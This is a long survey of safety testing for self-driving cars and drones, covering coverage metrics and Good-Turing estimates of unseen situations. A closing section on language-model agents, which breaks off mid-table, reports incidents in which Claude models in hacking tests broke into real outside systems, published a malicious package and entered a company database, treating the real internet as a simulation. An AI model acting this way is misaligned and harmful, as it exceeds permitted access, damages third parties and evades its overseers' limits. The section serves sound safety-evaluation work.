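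To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them. It then passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the fault lay in perception. The simulated lidar data had been too clean to reveal it. The simulator also made the car's left turns about 45% too tight, but this did not change the result once perception was correct. A large mismatch between simulation and reality can therefore affect a test result less than a less obvious one.

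With only eight runs in each setting, a difference as large as four failures against none would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the true rates were equal. With five runs in each setting, a difference of five failures against none would arise less than 1% of the time. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, which is encouraging but would be more persuasive with more runs and a full-sized car.

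A few real tests can help correct errors in a simulator's results that more simulated runs would not fix. Suppose the average closest distance to an obstacle is 1.5 metres over 1,000 simulated scenarios. The tester also runs 20 of these scenarios with a real car, and the average for those 20 is 1.6 metres in simulation and 1.3 metres in reality. Subtracting the 0.3-metre difference from 1.5 metres gives a corrected estimate of 1.2 metres for all 1,000. This works for an average if the 20 scenarios are a random sample of the 1,000, but it does not identify which scenarios will fail.

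How realistic a simulator must be depends on the purpose of the test. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that a simulator suitable for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) makes the same point about rain. Testers who set a simulator to a certain rainfall also need to know whether the simulated rain affects the sensors as real rain does, and whether any difference changes the test's conclusion.

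### What a track test adds

Tests on a closed track use real sensors, brakes and tyres, so they can reveal delays and hardware faults that a software simulation leaves out. Their results can also be compared with a simulation of the same test. Testers can stage dangerous situations with dummies instead of people and add virtual traffic to what the car detects.

But a track test does not reproduce a situation exactly, because testers cannot replicate environmental conditions on a proving ground (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). The angle of the sun or the wetness of the surface may differ between two runs an hour apart. Track tests are also slow. If each run takes ten minutes to set up and drive, the 300 passes needed for a 1% failure limit take 50 hours for one scenario.

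A car that passes on one track may still fail elsewhere. The end-to-end robot car completed all its real runs in the room where it had trained and none in the new room. A track with clean markings and few buildings may differ from a city street as much as those two rooms differed from each other. The track also contains only what the testers put there. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that they test on public roads as well, because the car can meet interactions there that their simulations may not represent well enough.

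## Measuring how much has been covered

A team that tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads soon has thousands of results, and a manager or regulator will want to know how much of the operating domain they cover. Teams usually answer with a coverage figure, the share of items on a list that the tests exercised. Testers have to choose that list, and their choice can affect the figure more than the tests do.

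### One set of drives, six scores

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) ran 100 five-minute simulations of city traffic and analysed each from the viewpoint of every vehicle in it, which gave 113,767 short segments of driving. Their software recognised features in each segment, such as a T-junction, oncoming traffic or rain. Every possible combination of features formed a class, and coverage was the share of classes that occurred at least once.

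| Features counted | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all conditions | Over 90% |
| Behaviour relative to other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and signs, plus other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The drives are the same in every row, but the score falls because each added feature multiplies the number of combinations. Three yes-or-no features form eight combinations and four form sixteen, so a suite that covers all eight drops to 50% when somebody adds a fourth feature that never varied in the tests. A long list of features can also make 100% unreachable, because the researchers' rules exclude some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a one-lane road, but not all of them.

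The gaps in coverage may be more useful than the percentage covered. When all features were counted, 3,702 classes never occurred, which is too many for anyone to read through. Checking pairs of features instead gave a list of only five that never occurred together, including a stop sign in heavy traffic, a scenario that a tester can build the same day.

### Situation coverage

To find gaps that code and requirements coverage miss, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed counting the situations outside the robot.

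In one example, a simulated car drives through a road network. Roads can leave a junction in four directions, and each road is either present or absent. Leaving out the case with no roads gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes. The car can also meet four types of road user: a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian. If it must meet each shape and each type of road user at least once, the tester has 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. If it must meet every type of road user at every shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60 combinations to cover. Fifteen tests, each with one junction and one road user, can cover all 19 items but only a quarter of the 60 combinations.

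A practical coverage rule has to let the tester calculate a percentage and, ideally, reach 100%. Testers can't calculate the share of all faults found because nobody knows the total number of faults, and they can't test every possible road map because there are far too many.

Each box also groups many situations. Ticking it after one test assumes that the car would behave the same way in all of them, or at least fail in the same way. Alexander and colleagues call this the *uniformity hypothesis* and describe how it could be false. Suppose the car's software ignores the way a lorry's back wheels swing out in a turn. The fault may cause a near miss only if the lorry and the car arrive from particular directions at particular moments, so a tester could tick all sixty boxes without finding the fault. The autopilots that passed a hard merge and then failed an easier one are another reason to doubt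 the hypothesis. A coverage rule therefore needs some argument for its choice of boxes, for instance that similar combinations have caused trouble before.

Testers must also decide when to count a situation as covered. They can count it before the run, because the map contains a crossroads and a lorry, or only after the car has met a lorry at a crossroads. Waiting is safer because the car may never meet the lorry there, but it makes planning harder because testers have to predict how the run will unfold.

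### Covering the operating domain and covering the data

Many developers take their scenarios from recorded traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes whether the scenarios cover the operating domain from whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings. A database could describe every second of a thousand hours of driving on dry motorways and still contain no rain. Another could include every listed kind of weather and manoeuvre but leave out much of what was recorded.

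To answer the question about the domain, they sort scenarios into categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and attach tags, such as "truck". Let N(l, c) be the number of scenarios in category c with tag l, and let n be the number of examples the tester wants of each combination. With L tags and C categories,

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(l, c)) / (n × L × C)

where the sum runs over every combination of tag and category. The cap at n stops a thousand ordinary examples from making up for a missing one.

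Three other metrics measure how much of the recordings the scenarios cover. *Time coverage* is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. *Actor coverage* is the share of relevant road users, for instance those that came within 50 metres, that play a main part in at least one scenario. The third metric is the share of time nearby that a relevant road user spent as part of a scenario, averaged over all relevant road users.

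de Gelder and colleagues tried the metrics on drone videos of German motorways containing more than 40,000 kilometres of driving. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and used 10 categories and 18 tags. Tag coverage was 100% for n = 10. The rarest combination occurred 12 times, so a more demanding tester would get a lower score. For n = 100, the published counts give about 97%.

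Time coverage was only about 75%, because in a quarter of the recorded moments no other vehicle was doing any of the ten things on the list. Adding one category, "no vehicle ahead", raised the score to 100% without any new recordings. The researchers give a more extreme example, in which two categories, motorway driving and all other driving, would cover every moment of any recording.

Actor coverage is harder to achieve this way. It was 100% for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but fell sharply when the researchers included neighbouring lanes. Vehicles two lanes away had no main part in any of the ten categories, which matters when testing a car on a wide motorway.

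The two goals also conflict. To describe more of the recordings, the tester adds categories, some of which will be rare. Each new category then needs n examples with every tag, so tag coverage tends to fall.

### What recent proposals count

Real traffic often contains several interactions at once, but fixed categories describe only one at a time. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) represents a moment of traffic as a graph. Each road user is a node, and lines between nodes show whether one is ahead of, beside or driving towards another. Software searches each graph for 18 small patterns, such as a vehicle following another with a third alongside. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes in a combined set of real and simulated traffic.

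The comparison between the two sources is more informative than the 62%. In one pattern, a vehicle at a junction pulls out of its lane and exposes the vehicle in front of it. This pattern appeared in 8.2% of scenes recorded in six American cities but only 0.3% of the simulated scenes. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of the real scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. A neural network can also map the graphs so that similar ones are close together. A region with many real scenes and no simulated ones then reveals a gap for which nobody had defined a pattern. But both methods use recorded traffic as the standard, so an event missing from the recordings does not appear as a gap.

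*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of 95 kinds of conflict from an American study of human driving. Examples include losing traction at the roadside and turning across another vehicle's path. People label a small number of video clips, a vision-language model learns from them and labels many more, and a smaller model learns to predict those labels from the car's own processed sensor data. This makes it easy to count conflicts across a large collection of drives. But like crash reports, the list may lack mistakes that only machines make, and if the car's perception misses an object, the smaller model may miss the conflict too.

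When a generator produces the scenarios, a tester also has to check that it delivered what the prompt requested. *WM-Cov* (2026) separates conditions that the tester requested, conditions that occurred in the simulation, and conditions that occurred in a valid run. In one trial, 304 of 360 requests to a simulator with a learned image generator ran in full, and the others ran only in part. The tool sorts each run by six features, including the type of interaction, the level of risk and the type of failure, and calculates

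coverage = α × Σ w_d × (share of the values of feature d that occurred) + (1 − α) × (share of selected pairs of values that occurred)

The tester chooses the weights w_d, which add up to 1, and α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between single values and pairs.

All these measures reward variety. A *representativeness* measure instead rewards a suite for resembling real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, calculate the distance between a suite and real conditions as

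distance = ½ × Σ |share of the suite in category k − share of real use in category k|

Zero means the proportions match exactly, and 1 means the suite and real use have no category in common. Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so the researchers combine a record of actual use with a prior estimate. They vary the weight of that estimate between two limits, which gives a range instead of a single number.

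### Two suites for the delivery drone

The delivery drone illustrates how these measures give different results. Suppose its operator has logged 100 flights and sorted them by whether the wind was strong and whether a person was below. Two testers each propose a suite of 100 tests.

| Conditions | Logged flights | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, nobody below | 80 | 82 | 25 |
| Calm, person below | 10 | 10 | 25 |
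| Strong wind, nobody below | 8 | 8 | 25 |
| Strong wind, person below | 2 | 0 | 25 |

This example uses the *WM-Cov* formula with α set to 0.5 and wind and people weighted equally. Both suites contain every individual value, so they score 100% on that part. Suite A has three of the four pairs and Suite B has all four, so Suite A scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 75% = 87.5% overall and Suite B scores 100%.

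The representativeness measure reverses the order of the two suites. Suite A's distance from the log is ½ × (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) = 2%, while Suite B's is ½ × (55 + 15 + 17 + 23) = 55%.

A log of 100 flights is short, so the result depends on how much weight the operator's prior estimate gets. If that estimate was that all four combinations are equally common, and it counts for as much as 5 to 20 logged flights, the distance is 4.6% to 11.2% for Suite A and 46% to 52% for Suite B. With 1,000 logged flights in the same proportions, Suite A's range narrows to between 2.3% and 3.1%. Suite A is more representative than Suite B in all of these cases.

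Which suite is better depends on where the faults are. If the drone fails on 30% of flights with strong wind and a person below, Suite B will almost certainly reveal the fault and Suite A cannot. If it fails on 2% of calm flights with nobody below, Suite A has an 81% chance of producing a failure and Suite B only 40%. The second fault would also cause more failures in service, 16 per 1,000 flights compared with 6, though they would probably be less harmful.

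Zhao and colleagues derive a general rule for cases where only one of n types of scenario is prone to failure. Dividing the tests equally among the types beats sampling from real use when the failure-prone type makes up less than 1/n of use. The threshold for the drone is a quarter of flights. An operator who doesn't know where the faults are could reasonably divide some tests equally, sample others from real use, and report both measures.

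The published example of the representativeness measure appears to use the test suite's own counts as the record of real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a suite of 1,600 scenarios with extra bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic, yet they report a distance from real conditions of only 0.1% to 0.5%. That distance shrinks almost in proportion to the weight of the prior estimate, as it would if the two sets of counts were identical. The formula is sound, but a tester has to supply it with records of real use from a separate source. The researchers acknowledge that both sets of data often come from the same limited recordings, and they plan to address this.

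### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The most direct experiment on driving software gives coverage little support. Hawkins and Alexander planted faults in a simple simulated car that had to reach a target on randomly generated maps. They described each map by three distances: from the start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Each distance had six levels, which gave 216 boxes, one for each combination. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled an empty box. The comparison method used the same computing time but ran every map it generated.

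On average over five repetitions, the guided method filled about 80% of the boxes and the random method 36%. Both found all seven planted faults. A map chosen for coverage revealed 5.05 of them on average, compared with 4.50. The difference was largest for two faults in overtaking, probably because the guided method tended to produce longer journeys with more chances to overtake. In a further experiment, coverage ranged from 38% to 68% but explained only 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

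This was an easy test for random search. The researchers used the seven of twenty planted faults that were easiest to trigger, because the car's software was so immature that about a third of runs ended in an accident even without a planted fault. They expect coverage to help more with mature software and faults that need several conditions at once. That is plausible, since random search had already found every planted fault in this test, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

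The evaluation of *WM-Cov* started with 1,219 events from finished simulations. More than half were artefacts, such as emergency stops that a break in the simulator's map can cause. Each selection rule then picked 100 events.

| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
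| WM-Cov (coverage, risk, realism and validity) | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone was hardly better than choosing at random. But the 100 failures chosen for risk are not 100 different faults, because the valid failures in this pool were all collisions with a pedestrian or a vehicle.

Variety mattered more in another pool, which was built to imitate the output of a world model and contained six types of failure. Selecting for realism gave the lowest coverage, 32%, and found 70 failures but only three of the six types. Selecting for coverage gave 51% and found only 47 failures, but all six types. So low coverage can mean that a suite keeps finding the same few types of failure. Both comparisons also overstate how well the rules that use risk would work in practice, because the simulator had already produced the outcomes of the events being sorted, and a tester deciding what to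 run next does not know the outcomes yet.

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, compared ways of controlling simulated pedestrians. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian got in the car's way but left it room to avoid a collision. With one pedestrian per test, random movement produced very high coverage of situations and actions, but only 3.8% of the tests were interesting, compared with 16.0% for pedestrians that had learned by trial and error. The coverage figures for the two methods are not quite comparable, because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting, which left the trained pedestrians less time to produce new situations. The study also did not measure whether interesting tests found more faults. Still, it shows that random variation can easily raise a coverage score without producing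 many interesting tests.

Researchers studying ordinary software had reached a similar view earlier. Alexander and colleagues cite several demonstrations that tests a computer generates purely to satisfy a coverage rule tend to be poor. They also cite studies in which researchers deliberately put small errors into programs and found weaknesses in test sets that met the coverage rules for aircraft software. They call the stated reasons for trusting the strictest of these rules "extremely flimsy", but accept its use as one part of a larger safety effort. Sifakis raises a similar objection to counting activated neurons in neural networks.

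### How a score can mislead

A condition missing from the list cannot lower the coverage score, even if no test included it. Schallau and colleagues left out temporary changes to the road because their simulator had none, so a car could score 100% on their list of road features without ever encountering a coned-off lane. None of the 18 tags in the motorway study concerned weather or light, so its 100% tag coverage is no evidence that it covered rain. Testers who publish a score should also publish the list and any known factors it omits. Unknown factors will still be missing, although statistical methods can give some idea of how many kinds of situation remain unseen.

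Equal weights also ignore how common and how dangerous each item is. The drone's Suite A covers 75% of the combinations of wind and people, and the covered combinations make up 98% of logged flights. If the drone injures people only in strong wind with somebody below, the suite covers 0% of the danger. All three percentages are correct, but each uses a different weighting. Weighting by frequency needs a good record of use, and weighting by danger needs an estimate of harm, which is least reliable for combinations nobody has tested. The weights in the *WM-Cov* formula apply to whole features, so they cannot make a dangerous pair count for more than a harmless one.

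The coverage score becomes even less trustworthy once it is a target. A team that needs 95% by a deadline will look for the easiest way to fill the remaining boxes, such as putting a parked lorry beside a junction the car crosses at walking pace. It could also merge two difficult categories or add an easy one. Even an honest team's score can rise by mistake, because software that detects cut-ins where there were none will fill boxes for them.

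Testers can make this harder by ticking a box only when the interaction has actually happened and by requiring several varied runs for each box. Alexander and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, ten runs per box with different random details. They also think coverage may be most valuable as a check on tests that people designed for other reasons. For example, the drone's testers might build a suite from hazard analysis and past incidents, then find that no test combines strong wind with a person below. They can then add that test, whatever the overall coverage percentage.

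## Estimating what has not been seen

A coverage score counts only the items on the tester's list. Testers can use statistics to estimate how often a system will meet a type of situation that is missing from its records, without knowing what the missing types are. The estimate is based on the types that appear in the records only once.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose engineers have sorted 10,000 situations recorded by a fleet into types. Some types, such as a car cutting in, occur hundreds of times, but 40 occur exactly once. The engineers want to know the chance that the next situation will be of a type they have never recorded.

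They can pretend that each recorded situation in turn was the last to arrive. They take it out and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. If the type occurs twice or more, it does. If the type occurs only once, it does not, and the situation would have been new to them. This happens for exactly 40 of the 10,000 situations, so

chance that the next situation is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (situations recorded) = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

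This is the *Good-Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre (Favaro, Nipoti and Teh, 2014, *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*).

The estimate is slightly too high on average because the argument applies to a record of 9,999 situations, and the engineers have 10,000. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives an upper bound on this bias of about 2/n for n observations, or 0.02 percentage points here.

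Chance variation matters more. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives a formula for the typical error based on the numbers of types seen once and twice. If 15 types occur exactly twice, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.24% to 0.56%. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, which makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller.

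The 0.4% is the combined frequency of all the missing types. It could consist of 40 types that each make up one situation in 10,000, or 4,000 types that each make up one in a million. Ecologists estimate the number of missing types as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of types seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In this example the formula gives 40²/(2 × 15), or about 53. This is best read as a minimum, because very rare types barely affect the counts.

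Engineers may also want to know how far the 0.4% will fall if they keep recording. A related formula multiplies the number of types seen once, twice, three times and so on by growing powers of the ratio of new data to old, then alternately adds and subtracts the results. If ten types occur three times and the engineers plan to collect five times as much new data as they have, the first three terms are 40, −150 and +750, so the total is useless. Favaro and colleagues warn that the forecast can become unstable once there is more new data than old.

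### Finer types give a higher estimate

The engineers also decide what counts as a type. Suppose they count day and night versions of a situation as separate types. The 40 types seen once stay as they are. If six of the 15 types seen twice had one case by day and one by night, each becomes two types seen once, which adds 12. If eight of the ten types seen three times split into a pair and a single case, they add another eight. The number of types seen once then rises from 40 to 40 + 12 + 8 = 60.

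| How the engineers define a type | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is "driving" | 0 | 0% |
| The original types | 40 | 0.4% |
| The original types, by day or night | 60 | 0.6% |
| Exact speed and position of every road user | 10,000 | 100% |

Every row uses the same recordings. Merging types can never raise the estimate, so a team that wants a low figure can get one that way. A sensible definition groups situations that the system handles in the same way, but engineers often don't know which those are until they have tested them.

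### From species to software

Ecologists face the same problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to fuzzing. Each altered input corresponds to an insect, and the program's behavior on that input corresponds to the insect's species.

In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a software library that reads image files. Two inputs counted as the same species if they took the same path through the program and either both or neither crashed it.

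| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The Good-Turing estimate shows that discoveries had become about nine times rarer, although the last row alone would suggest that they were speeding up. No input had crashed the program, so any crash would have counted as a new species. The estimate is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

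This limit applies only to the kinds of input the fuzzer generates and to failures the tester's tools can detect. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a fault in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the fault, however small the estimate becomes. Similarly, a drone simulator that does not model gusts will never reveal a fault that appears only in gusts.

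The formula also assumes that inputs are always chosen the same way, but AFL uses what it has found to choose later inputs. A forecast based on the first ten minutes of results predicted that AFL would have run 71.7% of the library's statements after 15 minutes, but it had actually run 83.3%. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers of this kind, and that an engineer might need to test for orders of magnitude longer than the estimates suggest. Adaptive stress testing and evolutionary search also learn from earlier results, so the simple formula is unsuitable for the scenarios they produce.

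### What the 2026 paper on undiscovered defects proves

A fuzzer's inputs can be very different from what users do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, therefore apply the Good-Turing formula to beta testing, in which users try a program before its general release. If users have run into defects n times in total, and s of the defects turned up only once, the estimated chance that a user will encounter a defect nobody has seen is s/n.

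The proof uses an imaginary urn. Some of its colours are ordinary and can turn up repeatedly, while a reservoir produces a new colour with each draw from it. If the s colours seen once were ordinary and had a combined probability Q, the chance of drawing each of them once would be at most proportional to (Q/s)^s. If they all came from a reservoir with probability Q, the chance would be proportional to Q^s, which is s^s times as high. The most likely explanation of the sample is therefore that every colour seen once came from the reservoir, and the most likely value of Q is s/n.

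The paper also shows that s/n is, on average, at least as high as the true share of unseen defects, with the same small excess as in the argument about removing one situation at a time. However, s/n is not a safe upper limit in any single case. The researchers simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. With 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples. A release decision based on s/n therefore needs an added margin of error.

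The reports must also record every encounter. Many companies keep a list with one entry per defect, so every defect appears to have occurred once and the estimate comes out at 100%. A fleet operator would have to log the fiftieth coned-off lane as carefully as the first.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the estimate automatically covers defects hidden behind other defects, since users can reach the hidden ones only by getting past the first. That holds for the program as it stands, but not necessarily after a repair. Suppose 20% of a delivery drone's trial flights end early because of a known winch fault. The fault has occurred many times, so it adds nothing to s/n. Once engineers fix it, those flights will continue to stages they never reached before, where up to 20% of all flights could meet a new problem.

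### The coupon-collector method

A team can also ask how many situations it must record to be confident that it has seen every type above a certain frequency. This is a version of the *coupon collector's problem*, the problem of working out how many football stickers a child has to buy to complete an album.

If a type of situation has frequency p, the chance of missing it in S recorded situations is (1 − p)^S. This chance falls to 5% when S ≈ 3/p, the same formula as for failure-free miles. For a type that makes up one situation in 10,000, a 95% chance of recording it at least once therefore requires about 30,000 recordings.

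If there are a hundred such types, 30,000 recordings will miss five of them on average, and the chance of missing at least one is more than 99%. The chance of missing any of them is at most the sum of the separate chances:

100 × (1 − p)^S = 0.05

S ≈ ln(100 / 0.05) / p ≈ 7.6 / p

This gives about 76,000 recordings. At most 10,000 types can each make up at least one in 10,000 situations, so repeating the calculation with 10,000 types gives a number of recordings that is always sufficient, about 122,000.

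Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned the idea into a rule for when to stop collecting data:

1. Count how often each known type occurs in the recordings.
2. Add one imaginary type with a chosen frequency, such as one in 10,000, and scale the others down to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeat this many times.
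4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations.
5. Stop if the real recordings exceed this number and no new type has appeared.

They tried the rule on four sets of frequencies, three of them invented. For an imaginary type with a frequency of one in 10,000, three of the sets required about 30,000 recordings. The fourth required about 47,900, because it also contained fifteen known types that were almost as rare.

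Because the rule's second step uses only one imaginary type, a team can be 95% confident about any particular missing type but not about all of them together. If many types could be missing, the figures of 76,000 or 122,000 are more appropriate.

Even 122,000 recordings can leave a lot unseen, because rarer types may together make up a large share of situations. Suppose 10% of all situations belong to a million types that each occur once in ten million. The team could pass the coupon-collector test for types more common than one in 10,000, yet about one situation in ten would be new. The Good-Turing estimate would show this, since nearly all of those types in the record would have occurred only once. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that a heavy tail like this may make it economically infeasible to find enough of the dangerous types.

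### A test on German motorways

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the coupon-collector method to drone recordings of German motorways. Each scenario lasted three seconds and contained the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight others around it. A neural network sorted 9,841 scenarios into clusters of similar ones. The researchers set the maximum number of clusters at 64, 128 and 256, although the network used only 253 in the last case. They then calculated how many scenarios a team would need for 95% confidence of having seen every type:

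| Clusters | Imaginary type: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

By the standard in the first column, the 9,841 scenarios are more than enough with 64 clusters but less than a third of what is needed with 128. Roßberg and colleagues' results largely agree with those of Hauer and colleagues, although they conclude, contrary to the earlier study, that the number of types matters. The rarest type determines most of the result, and dividing the scenarios into more clusters tends to produce rarer types. In the last column, the imaginary type is the rarest in every row, so the number of clusters makes almost no difference.

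The data requirement may have risen almost eightfold, from 3,853 to 29,986, because of a single odd scenario. A cluster containing only one of the 9,841 scenarios would require about 3 × 9,841, or 29,500, which is close to the published figure.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison. The researchers selected similar numbers of scenarios in which the vehicle stayed in its lane, moved left and moved right, so the frequencies do not match ordinary motorway traffic. They also ran 100,000 simulations but needed trillions to meet their own precision target. The network assigns every scenario, however strange, to the nearest existing cluster, so it cannot identify new types. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no reliable measure for choosing the number of clusters.

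### Situations that arrive together

Both methods assume that observations are independent, but situations on the road often come in groups. If a street fair blocks a lane and 30 cars record it on the same afternoon, that type of situation is counted 30 times and no longer counts as seen once, although there was only one fair. Such grouping makes the estimate too low.

The estimate can also be too high when one observation contains many new types. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program that has run 99 times and has four parts that ran only once. On the hundredth run it enters a rarely used section, and the number of parts seen only once jumps to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible chance of 1,021%. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one part seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In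 their experiments with real programs, this method's typical error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's.

An operator can deal with both problems by treating a whole day as one observation. Suppose the 10,000 situations came from 100 days of 100 situations each. If situations were independent, a 0.4% chance of a new type in each would mean a 33% chance of at least one new type in a day. But suppose 45 of the 100 days contained a type recorded on no other day. The better estimate of the chance of seeing a new type tomorrow is then about 45%, though its margin of error is much wider because it comes from only 100 observations.

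### Changing conditions and wrong labels

The estimates also assume that situations will keep occurring with the same frequencies as in the recorded driving. A record from Phoenix in summer is of little use for predicting what cars will encounter in Boston in winter, and Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. A software update can change the frequencies even on the same streets, for example if the cars start choosing different routes. Zhao and colleagues note that such models can still be useful approximations when their assumptions do not hold exactly.

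Operators can check this against their own records. If 30 types occur once in the first 5,000 situations, the estimated chance that the next situation is of a new type is 0.6%, so the next 5,000 should add no more than about 30 new types. If they add 150, something has changed, and the operator should not rely on the latest estimate either.

Wrong labels can make the estimate too high or too low. If software mistakenly gives ten ordinary situations labels of their own, the number of types seen once rises from 40 to 50 and the estimate from 0.4% to 0.5%. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the software labels a flooded road as a wet one, the flood is not counted as a separate type, and such errors are probably most common in the situations that confuse a car's perception. People should therefore review a random sample of the situations labeled as familiar types, as well as the apparently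 new ones.

### New situations and harmful ones

Most new situations are harmless. A car may never have seen a lorry carrying a carousel horse and still pass it safely. The chance of harm from an unseen type of situation cannot exceed the chance of meeting one, but this limit is far too high to demonstrate safety. If a car meets one situation per mile and 0.4% of them are new, it will meet 400,000 new situations in 100 million miles. American drivers cause about one death over that distance, so the car would match them only if fewer than about one in 370,000 new situations were fatal. The Good-Turing estimate does not measure the share of new situations that are fatal.

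Engineers can better estimate the risk of unseen failures by counting failures separately. Böhme suggests treating an input that causes an error as a species of its own. If two of the 40 types seen once ended with a car stuck or in conflict with another road user, the estimated chance of a new type of failure is 2 / 10,000, or 0.02%. With only two cases, the margin of error is large, and the estimate still weights a blocked lane and an injured child equally. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge the same problem in their method and suggest weighting defects by severity.

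### One-off regional events

A rare event that affects a whole city violates several of these assumptions. Suppose a large power cut happens once in five years. A record of 100 days has about a 5% chance of including one. If the record doesn't include a power cut, the estimate is the same as it would be in a city that never loses power. If it does, hundreds of cars record dark traffic signals within a few hours, so this type of situation looks common and also adds nothing to the estimate.

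Harm can also come from the combined behavior of a fleet rather than from any single situation. A car may handle one dark signal well while the fleet jams the streets, as in the San Francisco blackout. For such dangers, the operator has to count regional events instead of the situations each car meets.

There are few such events to count. Waymo's cars got stuck in large numbers in San Francisco during the blackout, after the fireworks in July 2026 and in the floods that November. Each of these three events was of a different type, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next one will be of a new type is 3/3, or 100%. Three observations are far too few for a precise estimate, and recording more ordinary days would not improve it. Operators could pool records from many cities, but they would have to assume that emergencies in one city resemble those in another.

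## Testing AI agents that act through software

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes repeating this thousands of times. Agents can submit forms, delete records and log in to other people's computers, so they encounter situations nobody anticipated, as self-driving cars and drones do. But many of the testing methods that work for those vehicles are hard to apply to agents.

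Developers of driverless cars specify an operating domain, meaning the roads and weather the car is designed to handle. A general-purpose agent seldom has one, because the same model may repair a program and then fill in a form. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), for example, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. None of the prompts had stated which systems the exercise included.

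An agent's inputs are open text, which testers cannot divide into a few values as they can wind speed. The agent's own earlier output also becomes part of its input. Anthropic inserted a reminder about the permitted systems into a recording of one incident and let the model continue. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A test that checks only whether an agent obeys an instruction it has just received would miss this drop.

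Agents may also recognise a test and act differently. The usual worry is that a model will behave well only while watched. In the 2026 incidents, however, models treated the real internet as a simulation and behaved worse.

### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target computer. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released products have, which is normal in tests of hacking ability. The seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

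| Model | What happened | How the model explained the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real | Part of a replica of the entire internet |
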